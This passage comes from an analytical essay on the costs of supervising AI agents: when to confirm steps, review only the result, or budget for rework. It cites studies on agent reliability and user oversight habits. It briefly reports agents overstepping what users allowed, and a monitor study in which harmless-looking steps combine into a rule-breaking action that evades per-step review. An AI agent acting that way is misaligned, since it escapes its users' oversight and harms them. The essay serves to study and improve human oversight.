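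One way to extend the model is to add a term *H*ₘ to the solver's cost of an error at step *m*. This term would be the total loss from all irreversible steps between *m* and the next check, divided by *y* to convert it to seconds. A 2,000-euro transfer would then add 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, while the other terms are seconds or minutes. The solver would place a check just before the transfer without any special instruction.

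That still would not catch a wrong account number in the transfer itself, because the solver's checks cover only steps the agent has already taken. The agent would have to show the user the transfer before making it. Requiring approval also protects a user whose estimate of *p* is too high, which an extended cost term alone would not do.

### Losses that are hard to price

The rule needs a figure for *L*, which the factory literature suggests is the hardest one to find. Trippi writes that the costs of undetected defects, such as lost goodwill, may be the most difficult to establish in practice. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, denies that anyone can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer or the resulting lost business. He also guesses that Japanese manufacturers would never have adopted statistical quality control if they had relied on cost-benefit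 analysis in 1949.

*Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995) examines Deming's rule for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors and concludes that companies seldom have the information it requires. The rule uses the defect rate to decide whether to inspect parts, but companies have to inspect parts to learn that rate. The same analyst can also get completely different results by including slightly different costs, and may overstate *k*₂ when information is missing, which makes inspecting everything the usual practice. The equivalent for agents would be a confirmation prompt before every action.

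The difficulty is less serious when the loss is clearly large. In the transfer example, the expected loss that asking prevents is more than 270 times the cost of asking, so asking would still be worthwhile if the estimated loss were a hundred times too high. The user also doesn't need to put an exact price on an embarrassing email. With the values above, they only have to judge whether sending it to the wrong person would be worse than losing about 7 euros. Some cases will still be too close to judge, but a wrong choice in those cases costs little on average.

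The loss also depends on what the user can still do afterward. A wrong flight may cost a rebooking fee instead of the full fare, and a file in the trash takes seconds to restore. Keeping a backup or holding an email for a few minutes can therefore turn an irreversible step into one the ordinary schedule can cover.

### Harmless steps that add up

When several actions could go wrong for the same reason, their expected loss should be calculated together. Suppose the agent pays the 2,000 euros in 400 installments of 5 euros. Each is below the 7-euro threshold, so the agent never asks. But if the account number is wrong, all 400 payments go to the wrong place. The chance of losing 2,000 euros is still 5%, and asking once before the first payment would still prevent 45 euros of loss on average.

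That fix works only if someone can see that the actions belong together. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice case, the final request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. Their monitor records which data went into each file and uses that history to work out what the next action would do. It detected 89% of 120 rule-breaking requests. When it also blocked the actions it flagged and those it lacked the evidence to judge, one agent caused an unsafe effect in 5% of runs, down from 43%, but completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

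Showing people the combined effect has been less reliable. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence interface, the same number as with the full log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may not convey a dependency that runs through several intermediate files.

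## Which choice suits the agents and tasks of 2026?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on simulated agents that would finish only about 30% of their tasks without an error. Agents have since become more accurate, which favors reviewing only at the end. But people also give them longer tasks, which favors checking along the way and can cancel out the effect of better accuracy.

### Errors per task

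If the user has every mistake repaired, the agent gets an average of *N*(1 − *p*) steps wrong on the first attempt. The next table shows the 16-step image-editing example, then the same example with ten times as many steps, a tenth of the error rate, or both. The totals use the formulas for going back to the first error and are in seconds beyond the first run.

| Steps | Accuracy | Errors per task | Confirm every step | Review only the end |
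|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 196 | 187 |
| 160 | 0.991 | 1.44 | 1,633 | 1,424 |
| 16 | 0.991 | 0.14 | 163 | 27 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 14.4 | 1,964 | 13,401 |

When task length and agent accuracy increase together, end-of-task review remains slightly faster than confirming every step. It takes a sixth as long if only accuracy improves, but almost seven times as long if only length grows. With these timings, the two policies take equal time at about 1.7 errors per task, almost regardless of the number of steps. If the agent starts over after each failure and its running time isn't counted, they take equal time at about ln *N* errors for a task of *N* steps, which is 2.8 errors for 16 steps and 4.6 for 100.

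The number of errors doesn't settle how many checks to place in between, because a longer task also has more work to lose. Without a check halfway, an error costs the user and the agent about half the task in searching and rerunning. With one, it costs about a quarter. A halfway check therefore pays when it takes less time than

(errors per task) × (time to run and inspect the whole task) / 4

Suppose a run takes an hour, reading through it takes 15 minutes, and a halfway check takes 5. The check is worthwhile once the agent averages more than about 0.27 errors per run, which means it finishes fewer than about 77% of such tasks cleanly. In the 160-step task with an accuracy of 0.991, checking every 16 steps takes 274 seconds, far less than confirming each step or reviewing only at the end.

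### Is the error rate constant?

Few users know *N* or *p*, but they may know how often an agent completes tasks of a given length. They can use that success rate instead if errors occur at a constant rate per unit of work, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using data from METR. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

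If the chance of failure per human-minute is constant, that horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours finishes half of its two-hour tasks, a quarter of its four-hour tasks and an eighth of its six-hour tasks. The average number of errors per task that the agent doesn't repair itself is 0.69 times the task's length in half-lives. A success rate of 30% therefore corresponds to a task of 1.7 half-lives. The tie at 1.7 errors corresponds to a task of about 2.5 half-lives. If people lengthen their tasks in proportion to the half-life, the better of the two extremes stays the same.

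A constant failure rate also implies that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the one for 50%. METR had found it to be four to six times shorter, so agents fail on short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts. Ord gave up the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the rate change. The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*k*), where *τ* sets the scale and *k* the shape. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is lower. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

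If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, it succeeds 93% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and 6% of the time on tasks four times as long as the horizon. If the risk falls as the task goes on, with a shape parameter of 0.6, the success rates are 84% and 20%. If the risk really does fall, users should check early and then less often.

But the curve may not describe what happens within a task. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the same curve even when each task has a constant failure rate. Suppose the agent's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Success falls from 100% to 72% over the first hour. Beyond ten hours, nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks, and the success rate takes another ten hours to halve. The risk seems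 to fall only because the hard tasks have dropped out.

Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, however much the tasks differ. The task with that same chance of success is more than twice as long if the rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises. In METR's data, Ruiqi Zhao found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling rate. In the older data release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models indicated a rising rate. In the newer release, the intervals for nine of ten strong models did so in the main analysis, but none did when the analysis was limited to tasks with measured human times.

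A rising rate would fit agents whose mistakes lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues estimated by hand that 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled this pattern, as did 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on the household game ALFWorld. But the rate would also appear to rise if the difficulty of tasks for agents grew faster than the time humans need to complete them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths.

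Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 human minutes, but outside that range it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A constant rate still seems a fair starting point for planning checks, mainly because the evidence against it points in both directions. If a user knows that a particular task is unusually hard, that knowledge is a better guide than any average for tasks of its length.

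### How long are the tasks agents can finish?

METR's time-horizon estimates grew quickly but became less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the wide interval is that few tasks are that long, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were still rising and becoming harder to measure.

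That update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks whose answers a program can check but did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A person's review matters most for work that calls for judgment, so a horizon measured on software tasks probably overstates how far a user can let an agent run on a report or a research plan.

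Companies' own records give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary, argues that OpenAI's internal horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

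If errors occur at a constant rate per step, OpenAI's two figures correspond to 1.5 errors per task in March and 0.8 in October. For a 16-step task with the image-editing timings, this drop would cut end-of-task review from 183 seconds to 102, but per-step confirmation only from 195 to 178. At the October rate, checking every four steps would take 74 seconds. This is an illustration, since OpenAI's tasks did not come in 16 equal steps, but it suggests why recent progress favors fewer checks, though intermediate checks can still save time.

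### Reviewing a finished draft

Sometimes a user knows only what share of finished drafts they accept. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this share to estimate time savings in *GDPval*. For 220 tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared deliverables by OpenAI's GPT-5 and other models with those of a human expert, without being told which was which. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to complete a task and a reviewer took 109 minutes to review the work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and reviewers preferred its work 39% of the time.

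In the model, an expert asks for a draft and reviews it. If it isn't good enough, they do the whole task by hand. With *s* as the share of drafts they accept, *H* as the time to do the task by hand, *R* as the review time and *M* as the model's time, the expected total is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *s*)*H* = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The expert can also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which takes

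(*M* + *R*)/*s* = 113.5/0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

or 1.39 times as fast. Reviewing takes about 280 of those minutes. This second formula is the chaining formula for end-of-task review, with *s* in place of *p*^*N*.

Either way, each draft takes 113.5 minutes and has probability *s* of saving 404 minutes, so asking for one saves time on average only if *s* is above 113.5/404, or 28%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29%, was barely worth using. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, was not worth using, and asking it repeatedly until a draft was acceptable would have taken, on average, more than twice as long as doing the work by hand.

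Repeated tries may help less than the formula suggests, because it gives every new draft the same chance of success, and an agent that fails a task once may well fail it again. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the formula's assumption too pessimistic, since the expert can improve the prompt and gets faster at reviewing. But Ruiqi Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's observation that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, returning the agent to just before its error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

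The standard for accepting a draft may matter even more. GDPval counts a success only when the reviewer prefers the model's work to the expert's. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. A user who accepted all but the bad or catastrophic drafts would keep roughly 82% of them and would work 2.2 times as fast by trying the model once.

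### How much could cheaper repairs add?

Redoing a rejected draft from scratch is the slowest way to fix it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varies the time a fix takes from a full redo down to zero, which puts the speed-up from one try between 1.12 and 3.56 (404/113.5). Even a model that never failed couldn't exceed the upper figure if someone spent 109 minutes reviewing every draft. Lijo also points out that GDPval assumes perfect reviews, so it doesn't count the defects reviewers miss.

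GDPval does not consider a check partway through a task, which might save more time than another try. Suppose the expert could review each task in two halves, each taking half the time, and each half succeeded independently with probability √0.39, or about 0.62. Redoing each half until it was right would take 182 minutes in total instead of 291, because the expert could reject a faulty half without reviewing a whole draft. The saving would disappear if splitting the review added more than about 68 minutes to one pass through the task, for instance because the first half makes little sense without the second.

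The next table puts OpenAI's internal success rates into the GDPval model, keeping GDPval's times.

| Success rate used | Share accepted | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March 2026 | 23% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Writing code that serves models, October | 25% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 in GDPval | 39% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 1.22 | 1.64 |
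| Monitoring training runs, October | 79% | 2.04 | 2.81 |

These times were measured only for the tasks in the GDPval row. The other rows are illustrative, since OpenAI's tasks differ in length and content and its staff may need quite different amounts of time to review them. Still, even within this one company, a researcher who reviewed only finished work in October could have saved a lot of time on one kind of task and lost some on another.

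Once most drafts are good, review time limits the gain, so the next question is how long to review. Lijo assumes that a defect, if there is one, takes an average of *κ* minutes to find, and that the chance of not having found it falls exponentially with time. The reviewer should then check only if the share of defective drafts is above

*q*† = *κ* / (cost of a missed defect − cost of repairing a found one)

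and should spend *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes on it, where *q* is the share that is defective. If a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with after delivery, *q*† is 0.85%. At a defect rate of 10%, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes, and at 1% less than one. A better agent saves time in this model, but the share of defects that get through stays at *q*† until the agent is good enough not to check at all. To be 95% confident that it is, the user needs 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect.

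The answer depends on how accurate the reviewer believes the agent is. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt stated the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it stated 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the final briefs were wrong. The reviewer corrected the mistake whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Human reviewers may behave differently, but an outdated impression of an agent's accuracy could mislead them in the same way.

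### What products and users do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 68% of deployed agent systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. With the image-editing timings, the square-root rule gives a ten-step interval when accuracy is about 0.985. That accuracy is plausible for a good agent, but a product may also stop after ten steps because its tasks are short or its makers are cautious.

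Approval requests are also common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production systems in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen asked users to approve actions while the agent was running, sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, and fourteen let users write rules for it. The survey predates Claude Code's switch to automatic checks by default, which came four months later.

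Users of Claude Code also seem to change how they supervise it as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which the cost models with fixed checkpoints don't include.

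Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The shares below are of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose more than one practice.

| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69% |
| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits before the agent starts | 50% |
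| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |

Many people evidently combine these practices or switch between them. Seventy percent watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 32% step back after the agent has been reliable. Both habits are roughly in line with the cost models. Forty-eight percent say they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. One interviewee complained that the requests defeat the purpose of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

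These habits are poor evidence of which policy is best. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee described hardly reviewing anything when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. People also choose their policy to suit the task. If they review only the end of easy tasks and go step by step through hard ones, end-of-task review will look more reliable than it is. People who miss an error may also never find out what harm their habit caused.

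Stated preferences have the same weakness. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When they could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them. Yet they had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped, so a preference for being asked doesn't show that people decide well when asked.

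### Budgeting for review and rework

A team planning a whole project needs a budget for supervision before it has seen a single run. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a cost model for software projects in which agents write much of the code. It adds up the cost of the language model, the infrastructure and the people. For each task, the cost of people is

hourly rate × (checks × hours per check + rejection rate × hours of rework per rejection)

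Four levels of oversight determine how often a person checks the agent's work: once per feature at the lowest level, then once per user story (a small piece of functionality), once per task, and after every action at the highest. A table sets the level based on risk, the agent's reliability, the complexity of the task and any regulation. Safety-critical work always gets the highest level.

El-Ramly's two examples use assumed figures. For a simple form field, a ten-minute review costs about $5, expected rework $1.50 and the language model 38 cents. For a complex feature that takes about 25 actions, a single one-hour review costs $50 and the language model $35. Expected rework adds $67.50, because the agent's output is rejected 45% of the time and each rejection takes three hours of work at $50 an hour. A study by Alaswad and colleagues, which El-Ramly cites, provides some evidence that checking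 and correction deserve this much attention. In it, 22 developers completed 110 tasks with the help of language models, and validation and manual correction were the main drivers of effort.

The formula gives the cost of a level of oversight, but it can't show which level is best because it assumes that the number of checks doesn't affect the rejection rate or the hours of rework. Each extra check therefore adds to the total, and the lowest level always looks cheapest. Suppose the team confirmed all 25 actions of the complex feature at five minutes each. Review would cost $104 instead of $50, and the formula would leave rework at $67.50. In practice, finding mistakes sooner should shorten the rework. Confirming every action would pay for itself if it cut rework from three hours per rejection to about 35 minutes.

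El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real projects. Calibration starts with a pilot of at least three tasks for each type of work and level of complexity, or 90 tasks for all 30 combinations. The team records the tokens used, the rejections and the retries. The hours spent on review and rework make up most of the cost in both examples, but they appear only in the plan for later studies, not in the calibration steps. To compare policies, a team would also have to run similar tasks at different levels of oversight and record the rejections, hours of rework and defects found after delivery at each level.
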